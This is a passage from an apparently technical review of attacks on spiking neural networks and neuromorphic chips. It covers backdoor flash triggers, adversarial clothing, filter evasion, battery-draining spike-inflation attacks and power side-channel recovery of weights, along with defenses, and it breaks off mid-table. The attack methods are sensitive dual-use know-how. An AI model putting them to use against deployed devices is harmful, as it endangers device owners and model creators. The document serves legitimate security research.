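The clean network's accuracy also gives a rough idea of what a flashing light can do without a backdoor. The network classified 61.5% of the flashed recordings correctly, against 76.4% of the normal ones. The two sets are small and contain different recordings, so the 15-point gap is only approximate. But the flashes seem to have lowered the network's accuracy somewhat, even though nobody had optimized them for that.

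The researchers attacked spiking networks but describe no test on a neuromorphic chip. Their physical test used one camera and four people, and they list changing light, background activity and bad weather as conditions still to test. Such physical tests are rare. *T-Backdoor* (2026), a September paper on a newer SNN backdoor, cites only one earlier attack with triggers recorded by real event cameras.

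Defenses did better on gestures than on the other datasets. In fine-pruning, the defender removes the least active neurons from a layer and briefly retrains the network on clean data. On gesture recordings edited to include three separated flashes, this reduced the attack's success rate from 90.3% to 8.5%, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On CIFAR10-DVS, a set of photographs shown on a screen and recorded with an event camera, the success rate fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows about fine-pruning can design the backdoor to survive it.

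The trigger seems less stealthy than the researchers claim. They call it highly stealthy because standard measures of image similarity barely detect it, but they also found that a frame filled with the same value has almost no entropy, a measure of how varied its contents are, and is easy to spot in a single recording. A program could check every frame with little computation, although the researchers consider this impractical for large datasets. The physical trigger is also conspicuous, at least with a flashlight 20 centimeters from the lens.

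### Invisible light pulses

An attack that fools an unmodified network would be more worrying, because the attacker wouldn't need access to the training data. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* (Ben-Gurion University, Israel, 2025) describes such an attempt against SNNs. The attack uses specially designed light pulses, which the abstract calls undetectable, to disrupt the timing of events from the camera. The paper appeared on October 28 in the proceedings of an SPIE optics conference.

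The abstract reports "high success rates" but gives no figures, distances or lighting conditions, and it doesn't name a neuromorphic chip. The attack is therefore hard to judge, and for now the abstract is weaker evidence than Flashy Backdoor.

The field trial by Boehrer and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO shows that an event camera can respond strongly to light that people don't notice. The researchers wanted to detect lasers, not fool a network. They put a near-infrared laser in a hut on a mountain in Germany and an event camera in the valley, 2 kilometers away. The laser had an average power of 200 milliwatts and fired 1,000 pulses a second. It wasn't visible in the camera's ordinary grayscale image, but it produced a bright spot in the event data. Even when the researchers shook the camera by hitting its tripod, the laser caused far more events than the shaking did.

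The laser swept a narrow vertical strip of light across the valley 25 times a second. Based on the laser's stated divergence, the strip was about 1.6 meters wide and 76 meters tall at that distance, so an attacker with such equipment wouldn't have to aim very precisely. The trial didn't test whether the events the laser triggered in the camera would change a network's answer.

Boehrer and colleagues got a stronger response with a smaller lens opening, and attribute this to the camera's greater sensitivity in the dark. The simple pixel model doesn't predict this effect, because a smaller opening dims the laser and the background by the same factor. An attacker who computes light pulses with that model should therefore expect errors and test the pulses on the same kind of camera.

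The trial also suggests a defense. The sweeping beam left a regular 25-hertz pattern in the events, which shaking didn't produce. A device could look for pixels with unusually frequent or regular events, although an attacker could vary the timing of the pulses.

A cruder attack floods the network with events, which may also drain the device's battery. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) includes event flooding among seven attacks on a self-driving car, but only in the driving simulator CARLA, so it doesn't show that a real lamp could produce the same flood.

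### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

Clothing can also change what an event camera records, because every light or dark edge on it causes events as the wearer moves. In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed black-and-white clothing to stop a detector from finding the wearer. They attacked RVT-B, a conventional event-data detector that has no spiking neurons, and didn't run it on a neuromorphic chip. They needed white-box access to the detector but not to its training data.

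One attack began with a grid of black and white squares on a moving 3D model of a person. A program rendered a video of the model, converted it to events with a contrast threshold of 0.2 and passed the events to a detector. Every step was differentiable, so the program could calculate how the color of each square affected the detector's confidence. It used more than 114,000 body poses and varied the camera angle and figure size so that the pattern wouldn't depend on one view.

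The table shows the digital results when the detector kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25. A missed sequence is a short series of event frames in which the detector failed to find the pedestrian. The full texture measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Simulated clothing | Average precision | Missed sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain white | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain black | 43.8% | 3.7% |
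| Random pattern, 60-pixel squares | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Optimized pattern, 60-pixel squares | 39.4% | 8.0% |
| Optimized pattern, 30-pixel squares | 14.4% | 43.2% |
| Optimized pattern, 10-pixel squares | 5.7% | 63.1% |

Much of the effect may come from the small squares rather than the optimization. With 60-pixel squares, the optimized pattern did only slightly better than the random one. Lin and colleagues don't report testing a random pattern with 10-pixel squares, so we can't tell how well ordinary clothing with a fine check would work. Covering the legs mattered most. The detector missed 21.9% of sequences with the pattern only on the legs, compared with 4.7% with it only on the upper body.

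Lin and colleagues then printed the best pattern on paper, cut it up and assembled it into clothes. People wearing these clothes, or one of two ordinary outfits, performed the same movements in front of a fixed DAVIS346 event camera. They don't say how far the people were from the camera. The correct answers came from YOLOv7, a conventional detector, which found the people in the camera's grayscale images.

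| Confidence threshold | Ordinary clothes, indoors | Adversarial clothes, indoors | Adversarial clothes, outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0% and 0% missed | 0% missed | 0% missed |
| 0.01 | 0% and 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% and 0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% and 0% | 74.3% | 46.0% |

The indoor result at 0.25 is strong compared with ordinary clothes. In simulation, the attack made the detector miss 63.1% of sequences, but those sequences had three event frames and the physical ones had ten, so the indoor result doesn't show that the attack worked better in reality. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker outdoor result to complex backgrounds and changing light. But they didn't test ordinary clothes outdoors, so we don't know how many of the 46% the detector would have missed anyway.

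The detector also performed poorly indoors before any attack. Its average precision for people in ordinary clothes was only 14.5% and 18.0% at the 0.25 threshold, compared with about 50% for plain white clothes in simulation. A detector trained for indoor scenes might be harder to fool. Lowering the confidence threshold isn't much of a defense, although the table seems to suggest otherwise. Average precision for the adversarial clothes indoors was 0.0% at every threshold, so the extra boxes drawn at lower thresholds were apparently of little use.

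An SNN might be just as vulnerable to such clothing, since the attack changes the events before they reach any network. But this particular pattern may not transfer, because Lin and colleagues optimized it for RVT-B.

### Filters between the camera and the network

Event cameras produce some false events even in a still scene, so developers often filter the data before it reaches the network. *DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether two common filters also stop attacks.

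The background activity filter removes an event unless a nearby pixel has recently produced one. Noise tends to affect one pixel at a time, while a moving edge usually triggers several neighboring pixels at about the same time. The developer sets the maximum distance and time between the events.

The mask filter counts the events from each pixel and deletes all events from any pixel whose count exceeds a limit T. The version by Marchisio and colleagues counts over a complete recording before deleting anything, so a live device would need a running count instead.

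The background activity filter should stop an attack that adds scattered events, and the mask filter should stop one that keeps the same few pixels active. Marchisio and colleagues found roughly this when they tested five attacks on spiking networks. The gesture network was 92.0% accurate without an attack or a filter.

| Attack | Added events | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, background activity filter | Accuracy, mask filter |
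| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | Chosen with gradients | 15.2% | Above 90% | High if T is at least 50 |
| Frame | All border pixels | 9.9% | Little improvement | High if T is large |
| Corner | A few pixels in a corner | 0% | 15.2% at best | High if T is large |
| Dash | Two neighboring pixels | 0% | 28.4% at best | High if T is large |
| Mask-filter-aware dash | Two pixels at a time, moving along a line | 8.0% | Up to 59.1% | 71.2% if T is 25, below 23.5% if T is at least 50 |

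The last attack is designed to pass the mask filter. It activates two neighboring pixels for a set number of frames, 50 in the version shown, and then moves to the next two. No pixel is active long enough to exceed a limit of 50 or more, and the background activity filter often keeps the events too because the pixels are neighbors.

A stricter limit of 25 removes much of the attack but also deletes useful events, which reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points even with no attack or added noise. Accuracy under attack was 71.2%, about 21 points below normal, so the filter probably causes most of that loss. The developer has to choose between a loose filter that lets the attack through and a strict one that does similar damage on its own.

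Marchisio and colleagues ran the networks on graphics cards and edited the event data directly, without using a neuromorphic chip or creating the events with light. The last attack would be difficult to reproduce with a lamp because it needs up to 50 consecutive events of the same polarity from each pixel. At a contrast threshold of 0.2, 50 such events would require the 22,000-fold change in brightness calculated earlier. A flickering lamp would avoid this problem but would also add events of the opposite polarity, so each pixel would reach the mask filter's limit sooner. The spot of light would probably also cover more than two pixels.

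The filters would probably do little against the physical attacks that researchers have tried. A flash that fills the view activates neighboring pixels together, so the events pass the background activity filter, and a few flashes may not produce enough events per pixel to exceed the mask filter's limit. A developer could discard moments when nearly every pixel responds at once, but the device would then miss whatever happens when someone switches on a light. Adversarial clothing is even harder to filter out, because its events come from real edges on a moving person.

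## Inputs that raise energy use

The attacks described so far try to change a device's output. An attacker can also make the device use more energy to produce the same output, so that the battery drains faster while the device seems to behave normally.

### Counting synaptic operations

The work a chip does when one spike passes through one connection is a synaptic operation, or SynOp. *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on shrinking SNNs, gives the total for one input as

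SynOps = Σ s_k c_k

where s_k is the number of spikes that neuron k fires and c_k the number of its outgoing connections, or fan-out. A neuron with 500 connections that fires 4 times causes 2,000 SynOps, while one with 10 connections that fires 40 times causes only 400.

Multiplying the SynOp count by a chip's energy per SynOp gives a rough energy estimate. In *SpikeBill*, a simulator of chip energy use, Oh and Lee (2026) put a SynOp on Intel's Loihi 2 at about 23 picojoules (pJ). The addition alone would take about 0.9 pJ on an older manufacturing process, and most of the difference comes from reading the weight. The count is a simplification. According to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026), the chip skips the operation when a weight is zero, but with some storage formats it still has to read that weight.

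An attack can add spikes without changing the network's answer, as long as the original class still gets the most. For example, if a doorbell's "person" neuron normally fires 60 times and its "nobody" neuron 35 times, an attack that raises the counts to 90 and 70 still leaves the doorbell reporting a person, but the network does much more computation. A conventional network is less vulnerable to this because it performs nearly the same number of multiplications for every image, unless the hardware skips zeros.

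### SpikeAttack

Krithivasan and colleagues introduced the first such attack on SNNs, SpikeAttack, in 2022. They found that memory reads largely determine how long a network takes, and that these reads increase with the number of spikes arriving at its neurons. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes SpikeAttack as looking for a small change to an image that maximizes the total number of spikes, with a penalty if the network stops giving the correct label. The attacker needs white-box access.

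Krithivasan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images converted to spikes. The attack increased the number of spikes by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5, and the network's classification stayed the same for more than about 95% of images.

The attack can raise energy use only so far, because a neuron can fire at most once per time step. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues contrast attacks limited in this way with attacks on other systems whose workload can grow much further, such as one that made Microsoft's online translator respond 6,000 times more slowly.

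### A separate attack for each input

Raptis and Stratigopoulos extended the idea to event data in July 2026. Their per-input attack learns which entries of a recording to flip, as their earlier misclassification attack did, but it minimizes a weighted sum of three different terms:

1. For each neuron, the number of time steps in which it did *not* fire. This pushes every neuron toward firing all the time.
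2. One divided by the number of spikes from the output neuron of the original class. This rewards extra spikes for that class throughout the search, not only when the answer is about to change.
3. The variance of the difference between the original and altered recordings. In sparse event data this is roughly proportional to the number of flipped entries, so it discourages unnecessary changes.

They tested the attack on three simulated networks, using every recording in the test sets: 10,000 for N-MNIST, 2,264 for the Spiking Heidelberg Digits and 264 for IBM Gestures. "Same answer" is the share of recordings for which the attack left the network's answer unchanged, whether or not that answer was correct.

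| Dataset | Flipped entries | Spikes | SynOps | Same answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-MNIST | 5,494 | 1.87× | 1.50× | 99.5% | 98.2% → 97.7% |
| Spoken digits | 2,167 | 1.80× | 1.61× | 99.9% | 76.2% → 76.1% |
| Gestures | 54,569 | 2.46× | 2.60× | 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% |

On N-MNIST, spikes rose by 87% but SynOps by only 50%, so many of the extra spikes came from neurons with few connections. The first term treats all neurons alike. Weighting each neuron by its fan-out would probably waste more energy for the same number of spikes. Krithivasan and colleagues similarly weighted each layer by its energy or running time in an earlier attack on conventional networks.

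Raising energy use takes many more input changes than causing a misclassification. The energy attack needed about 60 times as many changes as the misclassification attack by Raptis and Stratigopoulos, which flipped roughly 855 entries per gesture recording.

### One mask for every input

The second attack uses one mask of zeros and ones, the same size as a recording, for every input. The attacker combines the mask with each input by XOR, so wherever the mask has a 1, an empty entry becomes an event and an existing event is removed.

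Raptis and Stratigopoulos built the mask from ten training recordings per class. They computed how each input entry affected the first term above and averaged the results. Entries where a flip should add the most spikes were the most likely to receive a 1. They left out the term that preserves the original answer because that answer differs between recordings, so the term's gradients would largely cancel when averaged. They tested the mask on recordings they hadn't used to build it.

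| Dataset | Flipped entries | Spikes | SynOps | Same answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-MNIST | 2,936 | 1.39× | 1.19× | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% |
| Spoken digits | 304 | 1.33× | 1.24× | 73% | 76.2% → 65.8% |
| Gestures | 30,465 | 1.05× | 1.09× | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% |

The mask is much less stealthy than the per-input attack. It raises the error rate on N-MNIST from 1.8% to 9.8% and changes more than a quarter of the answers on spoken digits, so a user might notice the mistakes long before the extra battery drain.

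Raptis and Stratigopoulos say the mask achieves 43–74% of the per-input attack's spike inflation. But those percentages compare total spikes, including the ones the network would have fired without an attack. The mask causes about 45% as many extra spikes as the per-input attack on N-MNIST, 41% on spoken digits and 3% on gestures.

They don't report a control using a random mask of the same size, which would be especially useful for N-MNIST. If their sampling follows the standard formula, even an entry with no measured effect on the spike count had about a 0.25% chance of receiving a 1. Over 693,600 entries, this would give about 1,700 flips. The actual mask has 2,936, so much of the mask may be close to random.

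### From SynOps to battery life

Raptis and Stratigopoulos convert SynOps to energy at 23.6 pJ each, a published figure for the first Loihi chip. An unaltered gesture recording costs 8.98 millijoules (mJ), or about 380 million SynOps. The mask adds about 34 million:

34.2 million × 23.6 pJ ≈ 808 microjoules

At one inference a second, or 86,400 a day, this comes to about 70 joules a day. Over a year it is 25.5 kilojoules, or 7 watt-hours, which is less than one full charge of a typical phone. Even this rate is somewhat high, because each recording lasts 1.45 seconds. A device that processed them one after another would lose about 48 joules a day.

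These are estimates, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos leave measurements on a chip to future work. Their calculation omits static power, which a chip draws whenever it is on, and the energy for updating neuron potentials. For Loihi 1, Oh and Lee list an update energy of 51.2 pJ per neuron per time step, whether or not the neuron spikes. Over the 1,450 steps of a gesture recording, updates would add about 0.74 mJ for every 10,000 neurons. The attack barely changes static power or update energy, so including them would leave the added joules nearly the same but make the relative increase smaller.

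*Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Blouw, Choo and colleagues, 2018) reports that an idle Loihi system drew 29 milliwatts. After the system had run a model once, its idle power was about 70 milliwatts higher, probably because the chip's embedded conventional processors had become active. Combining these measurements with the gesture estimates gives the following rough figures for one inference a second.

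| Energy included | Without attack | Increase from fixed mask | Increase from per-input attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SynOps only | 9.0 mJ | 9.0% | 147% |
| SynOps and 29 mW idle power | 38.0 mJ | 2.1% | 35% |
| SynOps and 99 mW idle power | 108.0 mJ | 0.7% | 12% |

Busier systems also spend much of their power outside the spiking cores. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) reports that a board with 32 Loihi chips used 3.34 watts of static power, 2.09 watts for the embedded processors and 1.56 watts for the neuromorphic cores. If the cores used 9% more power, the total would rise by 2%. In measurements cited by Oh and Lee, static power made up 58–88% of the total on Loihi 2. A product designed for very low idle power would be more exposed than these research chips, although its camera and radio would use energy that the attack doesn't affect.

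Other omissions could make the true energy use higher. Oh and Lee give a range of 23.6 to 35.5 pJ per SynOp for Loihi 1, so the 808 microjoules could be about 1,200. The formula Raptis and Stratigopoulos use counts only spikes from the network's own neurons. It leaves out the SynOps that input events cause in the first layer, and the mask adds thousands of these events.

The spike counts may differ on a chip. Oh and Lee found that, for one convolutional network that processes event-camera data, the energy estimate was 74–80% higher with spike counts from a simulation that worked like training software than with counts from one that followed the chip's rules. They attribute this to differences in how neurons reset and when spikes reach the next layer. They made the comparison in simulation and didn't test the networks used in the energy attack.

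### Could an attacker use it?

Raptis and Stratigopoulos accept that the per-input attack is impractical on a live stream. Finding the best alteration on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-center processor, took an average of 1.1 seconds for a spoken digit, 4.6 seconds for an N-MNIST recording and about four minutes for a gesture. The attacker would also have to hold back each recording until its altered version was ready.

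They consider the mask the realistic threat because applying it takes at most a few microseconds. They suggest an attacker could apply it through a compromised camera driver, stuck pixels, a fixed light source or, for an audio sensor, a constant sound. The driver is the most convincing of these, since software can apply the mask exactly. But someone who controls the driver may have simpler ways to drain the battery, such as keeping the device awake.

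The light source is less convincing because an XOR mask deletes an event wherever the mask and the recording overlap, and an added light can't delete chosen events. This is an inference from how event cameras work, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested only the exact digital mask. But the deletions may not matter much. If these gesture recordings are about as busy as those used on Speck2b, each contains roughly 70,000 events in 47.5 million entries. A mask placed independently of those events would delete only about 45 of them while adding about 30,000.

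Placing the added events is probably harder. The mask specifies a pixel, a polarity and a millisecond for each event, and it has to start when the device's time window starts. A lamp can't place events that precisely. Stuck pixels would produce constant activity in a few places, which a simple filter could remove. An attacker could design a cruder pattern for a real lamp, but we can't tell from the figures for the exact mask how much energy that pattern would waste.

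The extra work could also reveal the attack by slowing the device. Raptis and Stratigopoulos found that the mask made the network settle on its answer about 42 time steps later (out of 300) on N-MNIST, 12 later (out of 1,450) on gestures, and 7 earlier on spoken digits. These counts don't include any increase in the time each step takes on a chip. *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) measured running time on Loihi 2 and found that it increased linearly with the SynOps on the busiest core, except at low loads, where it stayed at a minimum. An attack could therefore slow a busy chip noticeably but might not delay a lightly loaded one.

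### Monitoring spikes and events

Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest monitoring the inputs for unusual patterns and limiting spike rates during training, but leave both defenses to future work. A device could also raise an alarm when the spike rate inside the network is too high.

If the number of spikes per inference normally has a standard deviation of 20% of its average, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 1.6 times the average, would catch a typical per-input attack, which raises spikes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.46. It would usually miss the mask, which raises them by a factor of 1.05 to 1.39. Averaging over 400 independent inferences would reduce the standard deviation to 1%, making even the mask's 5% increase on gestures detectable in under seven minutes at one inference a second. However, real scenes change over longer periods than that. A doorbell camera records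 more movement in the afternoon than at night, and a long-term average would have to allow for this.

Counting events before they enter the network may work better against the mask. On gestures, the mask raises the network's spikes by only 5%, but it would add about 40% to the incoming events if the estimate of 70,000 per recording is right. The counter would still have to distinguish an attack from a busy scene. It would also miss an attack that lowers the neurons' stored thresholds without changing the input.

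Monitoring limits the wasted energy but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker who knows the alarm level can keep energy use just below it. A cap that discards spikes beyond a fixed number would protect the battery more reliably, but it could change the network's output, and an attacker might use the cap to cause mistakes.

Training the network to fire less would reduce its normal energy use but might leave more room for an attack to raise it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that such attacks gain little when most of a network is already active. A sparser network could therefore show a larger percentage increase under attack even if it used less energy overall, so a test of this defense should report both the percentage increase and the total energy use.

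## Recovering a model from power measurements and stored weights

A neuromorphic chip uses more power when more of its neurons fire, so an attacker who measures the power can learn something about the network. With enough measurements, the attacker may be able to work out the weights. On some devices it is easier to read the weights directly from memory. An attacker who has the weights can copy or sell the model, or use them to compute adversarial inputs in a white-box attack.

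### How power analysis works

A digital circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change, so the current rises briefly whenever the chip fetches a weight, updates a neuron's potential or sends a spike. A single trace of the current is usually too noisy to reveal a weight, so attackers combine many traces.

Suppose three neurons share one unknown weight w, as neurons in a convolutional layer do, and each has a threshold of 1. The attacker thinks w is either 0.4 or 0.6. The attacker sets each neuron's potential using inputs whose effects are already known, then sends one spike through w to all three.

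| Input | Potentials before the spike | Neurons that fire if w = 0.4 | Neurons that fire if w = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 2 | 2 |

Differential power analysis compares the average power of two groups of traces. Input B makes two more neurons fire than input C if w is 0.6, and one fewer if w is 0.4. Suppose each firing adds one unit of power and the noise in a trace has a standard deviation of 5 units. The attacker would learn almost nothing from one trace of each input. With 400 traces of each, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.35 units, so the attacker can easily tell +2 from −1.

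Correlation power analysis uses all the inputs together. For each candidate weight, the attacker calculates

r = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where h is the predicted number of firings, p the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ their averages. If the averaged measurements for inputs A to D are 12.1, 13.0, 11.1 and 11.9, the correlation is 0.99 for w = 0.6 and −0.58 for w = 0.4, so the attacker chooses 0.6. The correlation doesn't depend on the chip's baseline power or on how much power one firing adds, so the attacker needn't know either.

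### Counting spikes on an FPGA

In *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks* (2021), Caetano Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues measured the power used by Izhikevich neurons, a more biologically detailed model than integrate-and-fire, on an FPGA. They trained a conventional neural network to estimate from a short segment of a power trace how many neurons, from zero to five, had fired at once.

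The count was right every time when the FPGA ran one to five neurons. The researchers then added neurons with random weights as noise, still allowing at most five to fire together. With 60 neurons in total, accuracy fell to about 80%, still far better than guessing at random among the six possible counts. But the count doesn't identify which neurons fired.

In a separate experiment, they recovered weights from timing. They simulated one neuron with every possible weight at several input rates and recorded how often it fired in a table. They could then look up an unknown weight from the neuron's input and output rates. They identified all three weights they tested, but an attacker would need to see the neuron's output spikes, which are normally not accessible in a finished device.

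The researchers suggest combining the two methods. An attacker would use power traces to record all the spikes, separate that record into the firing rates of individual neurons, and use the table to convert those rates into weights. The researchers describe how this could work for the first layer but didn't try it on a network, and they leave deeper layers to future work.

### Recovering weights one neuron at a time

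*Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons within Spiking Neural Networks* (Probst, Brosch and Sigl, 2023) reports a stronger attack, which recovered weights as well as firing thresholds from an FPGA. The attack works even when the neuron doesn't fire. The attacker predicts the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that change when the neuron updates its stored potential.

If the potential is 5, or 0101 in binary, adding a weight of 2 gives 7, or 0111, and one bit changes. Adding a weight of 3 gives 8, or 1000, and three bits change. An attacker would therefore predict different amounts of power for the two weights, even though they differ by only 1.

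The FPGA ran one layer of 100 neurons, with 4-bit weights and no leak. The researchers sent random spike sequences to two inputs and looked at the 20th clock cycle after a reset. They calculated the correlation for each of the 256 possible combinations of two 4-bit weights.

The researchers couldn't recover the weights from total power use, even with 2 million traces, because all 100 neurons updated at the same time. Even in a simulation without measurement noise, the attack narrowed the 256 combinations to four or fewer in only 4.4% of cases. The researchers then removed the FPGA's packaging and placed a small probe over the chip to pick up a single neuron's electromagnetic field. With this probe, they needed about 2,000 traces to find the correct weights and about 200 more to find the threshold.

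Probst and colleagues argue that an attacker could recover an entire network this way, layer by layer. An attacker who knows the first layer can calculate which spikes reach the second, and so on. They say that the results for deeper layers look the same, but they don't show them.

The attack would be slow on a larger network. A plausible first layer for N-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits recorded with an event camera, has 2,312 inputs and 512 neurons. If recovering each pair of weights takes 2,000 traces, the attacker needs about 2.3 million traces per neuron and about 1.2 billion for the whole layer. Collecting them at 1,000 traces a second would take about two weeks, and the attacker would have to move the probe to each neuron. Someone who wants to copy a valuable product may still be willing to do this.

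*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on conventional accelerators, gives similar reasons why stealing a whole model is difficult. Many circuits work in parallel, and a model contains far more secret data than an encryption key. An N-MNIST network can hold about 9.5 million bits of weights, some 74,000 times as many as a 128-bit key. However, a stolen network may still work with some wrong weights, unlike a key, which is useless if even one bit is wrong.

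The attack might be easier or harder on a manufactured neuromorphic chip than on an FPGA. If a core updates its neurons one after another, fewer of them would contribute to the power at any moment, so even total power might reveal weights. But the manufactured chip packs its circuits more tightly, so a probe may not be able to pick out one neuron.

### Measurements on fabricated chips

*Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reports the first measured power attack on a fabricated analog in-memory computing chip. The 28-nanometer circuit stores its weights in ordinary SRAM and adds up results as electric charge. It is neither spiking nor memristive, and the attack recovered its input, not its weights.

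The chip ran the convolutional layers of an image classifier on a brain scan. It processed each 8-bit brightness value one bit at a time, so each step used only ones and zeros. More ones meant more activity in the circuit and a higher current. The researchers took the highest current in each step as an estimate a_j of the share of ones, scaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and calculated each pixel's brightness as

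b = a_0 + 2a_1 + 4a_2 + … + 128a_7

The reconstructed scan had a structural similarity of up to 0.71 to the original, where 1 means identical, and its main features were visible. Even exact counts of the 1s would have given only 0.92, probably because each step covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which blurs the image. The attacker only needs to connect to the chip's supply pins, without opening its package.

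A spiking crossbar also takes ones and zeros as input, so its supply current might reveal how many inputs are active at each time step. That would be a privacy problem for a medical wearable, even if the model stayed secret.

Sorrentino and colleagues suggest that Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth may also have traceable power signatures, but their review of power attacks cites no measurements on either chip, or on Akida, Speck or a fabricated memristive crossbar. This gap is a little surprising, because the AKD1500 and Speck development kits are inexpensive, and a power probe and an oscilloscope would be enough to start measuring.

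For conventional hardware, the survey describes MERCURY, an attack on an Nvidia accelerator design running on an FPGA. The attack recovered the network's structure from voltage fluctuations with an error rate below 1%, and an attacker could carry it out remotely. But this accelerator runs each layer on a fixed schedule, while a spiking chip's timing depends on its input.

### What simulations suggest about analog chips

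In *SCANN*, Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues (2023) simulated a small spiking network with two layers of three analog neurons each. Each voltage spike caused a pair of current peaks, which were taller for spikes from neurons than for input spikes. An attacker can therefore see when neurons fire and measure how long they take to reach their thresholds. That time depends on the synapses' resistance, the threshold, the number of neurons per layer and the size of the capacitor that stores the potential.

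Average power contains similar information. While a neuron's potential rises, one of its transistor circuits partly conducts and wastes current, so a neuron that charges slowly wastes more. Average power rose with the synapses' resistance, the threshold and the number of neurons per layer, so an attacker needs to know two of these to work out the third from average power alone.

The researchers say an attacker could estimate what share of the synapses have a high or low resistance, but not the resistance of each one. Manufacturing differences make the estimates harder. Across 1,000 simulated copies with random transistor variation, median power still rose with the threshold and with the number of neurons per layer. But an attacker who steals one chip can measure only that chip's power, which may be far from the median.

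*Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) studies conventional networks on RRAM crossbars. From simulated power traces, and without needing the stored weights, the researchers recovered the structure of LeNet, a small image classifier, including its layer order, number of output channels and filter sizes. Measurement problems can make the timing analysis fail, so they also simulated traces with different sampling rates and noise levels. Knowing the structure could help an attacker build a substitute model, because adversarial inputs often transfer poorly between directly trained SNNs with different architectures.

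*PowerGAN* (2023) describes a simulated attack on RRAM hardware that uses machine learning to reconstruct a user's private input from power traces. The attack assumes that the attacker knows how the chip is built.

### Using power to choose which inputs to change

Power measurements can also help an attacker who never recovers the weights. Merkel and Su, whose work Sorrentino and colleagues describe, simulated crossbars and found that power use reveals information about which inputs affect the network's error most. They used this information to compute adversarial inputs for single-layer and multi-layer networks without knowing the training data. They reduced the number of queries by using Bayesian optimization, a search method.

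The crossbar equation suggests why this can work. If the attacker applies a voltage V to one row and nothing to the others, the total current is V times the sum of the conductances in that row. If the chip represents each weight with two cells and keeps the unused cell near zero, the total current is roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the row's weights.

Suppose the first input has weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and the second has weights of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Their absolute values sum to 1.0 and 0.2, so the first input draws five times as much current. An attacker who can change only one input should usually start with that one. The current doesn't show whether to raise or lower the input, but the attacker can try both.

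This could replace some of the gradient information that a black-box attacker lacks. But in a deeper network, a large weight in the first layer may connect to a neuron that hardly affects the network's output. Merkel and Su's results also still need testing on real crossbars, whose wires and cells distort the currents.

### Device noise and flexible circuits

Device variation and noise can weaken some adversarial inputs, as tests on IBM's phase-change chip suggested, but they don't necessarily protect the weights. In *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a 2026 dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sapui simulated analog computing with RRAM and magnetic memory. Variation between devices and random jumps in current produced patterns in power consumption that depended on the data. Sapui recovered fixed weights using correlation analysis and attacks that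 first learn a device's behavior.

Recovering a model from power measurements is plausible because a weight stays the same while the attacker takes thousands of traces. Random noise averages out over that many traces, but fixed differences between devices remain and can even help identify a stored value.

*FlexSpy* (Sapui, Pal and Tahoori) studies spiking circuits on thin, flexible materials, for products such as wearable health monitors. These circuits have thin packaging and share supply lines, which makes their power easier to measure and some common defenses harder to use. The paper reports that an attacker could identify the class of the input and reconstruct how active each layer was. These results also come from simulation.

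### Reading the weights from memory

An attacker who can copy the weights from a flash chip on the board doesn't need power analysis. Lee and colleagues describe similar attacks on DRAM, which keeps its contents briefly after losing power, so an attacker can move it to another machine and read it there.

Memory inside the chip is harder to reach. An attacker can open the package and touch a tiny probe to the wires, or remove the chip's layers one by one and photograph them. Researchers have also made on-chip SRAM keep its data when the rest of the processor lost power, but Lee and colleagues note that the demonstrations used only general-purpose processors.

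For a digital chip, a good defense is to encrypt the flash with a standard cipher and decrypt the weights only inside the chip. This is difficult for a non-volatile crossbar because it computes with the conductances of its cells, so the cells normally have to hold the real weights, and they keep them when the power is off. *SNNGX* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can read the unencrypted weights from an RRAM chip while it is powered off.

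### Encrypting a few sign bits

Wong and colleagues propose storing a deliberately damaged network. They flip the sign bits of a few weights and keep the list of flipped positions, which acts as the key, in a separate secure memory. They choose the positions with a genetic algorithm, which doesn't need gradients:

1. Create 100 versions of one layer with nearly all the signs flipped.
2. Run each version on a few recordings and score it by its accuracy and its number of flipped signs. Lower is better for both.
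3. Keep the best 60% and combine pairs of them to make new versions.
4. Restore some of the original signs at random, and repeat from step 2 until only a few flips remain.

The table shows results for simulated networks with 8-bit weights. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen bits that had to be encrypted to cause about the same loss of accuracy.

| Task | Bits in the model | Encrypted bits | Accuracy before → after | Random bits for the same effect |
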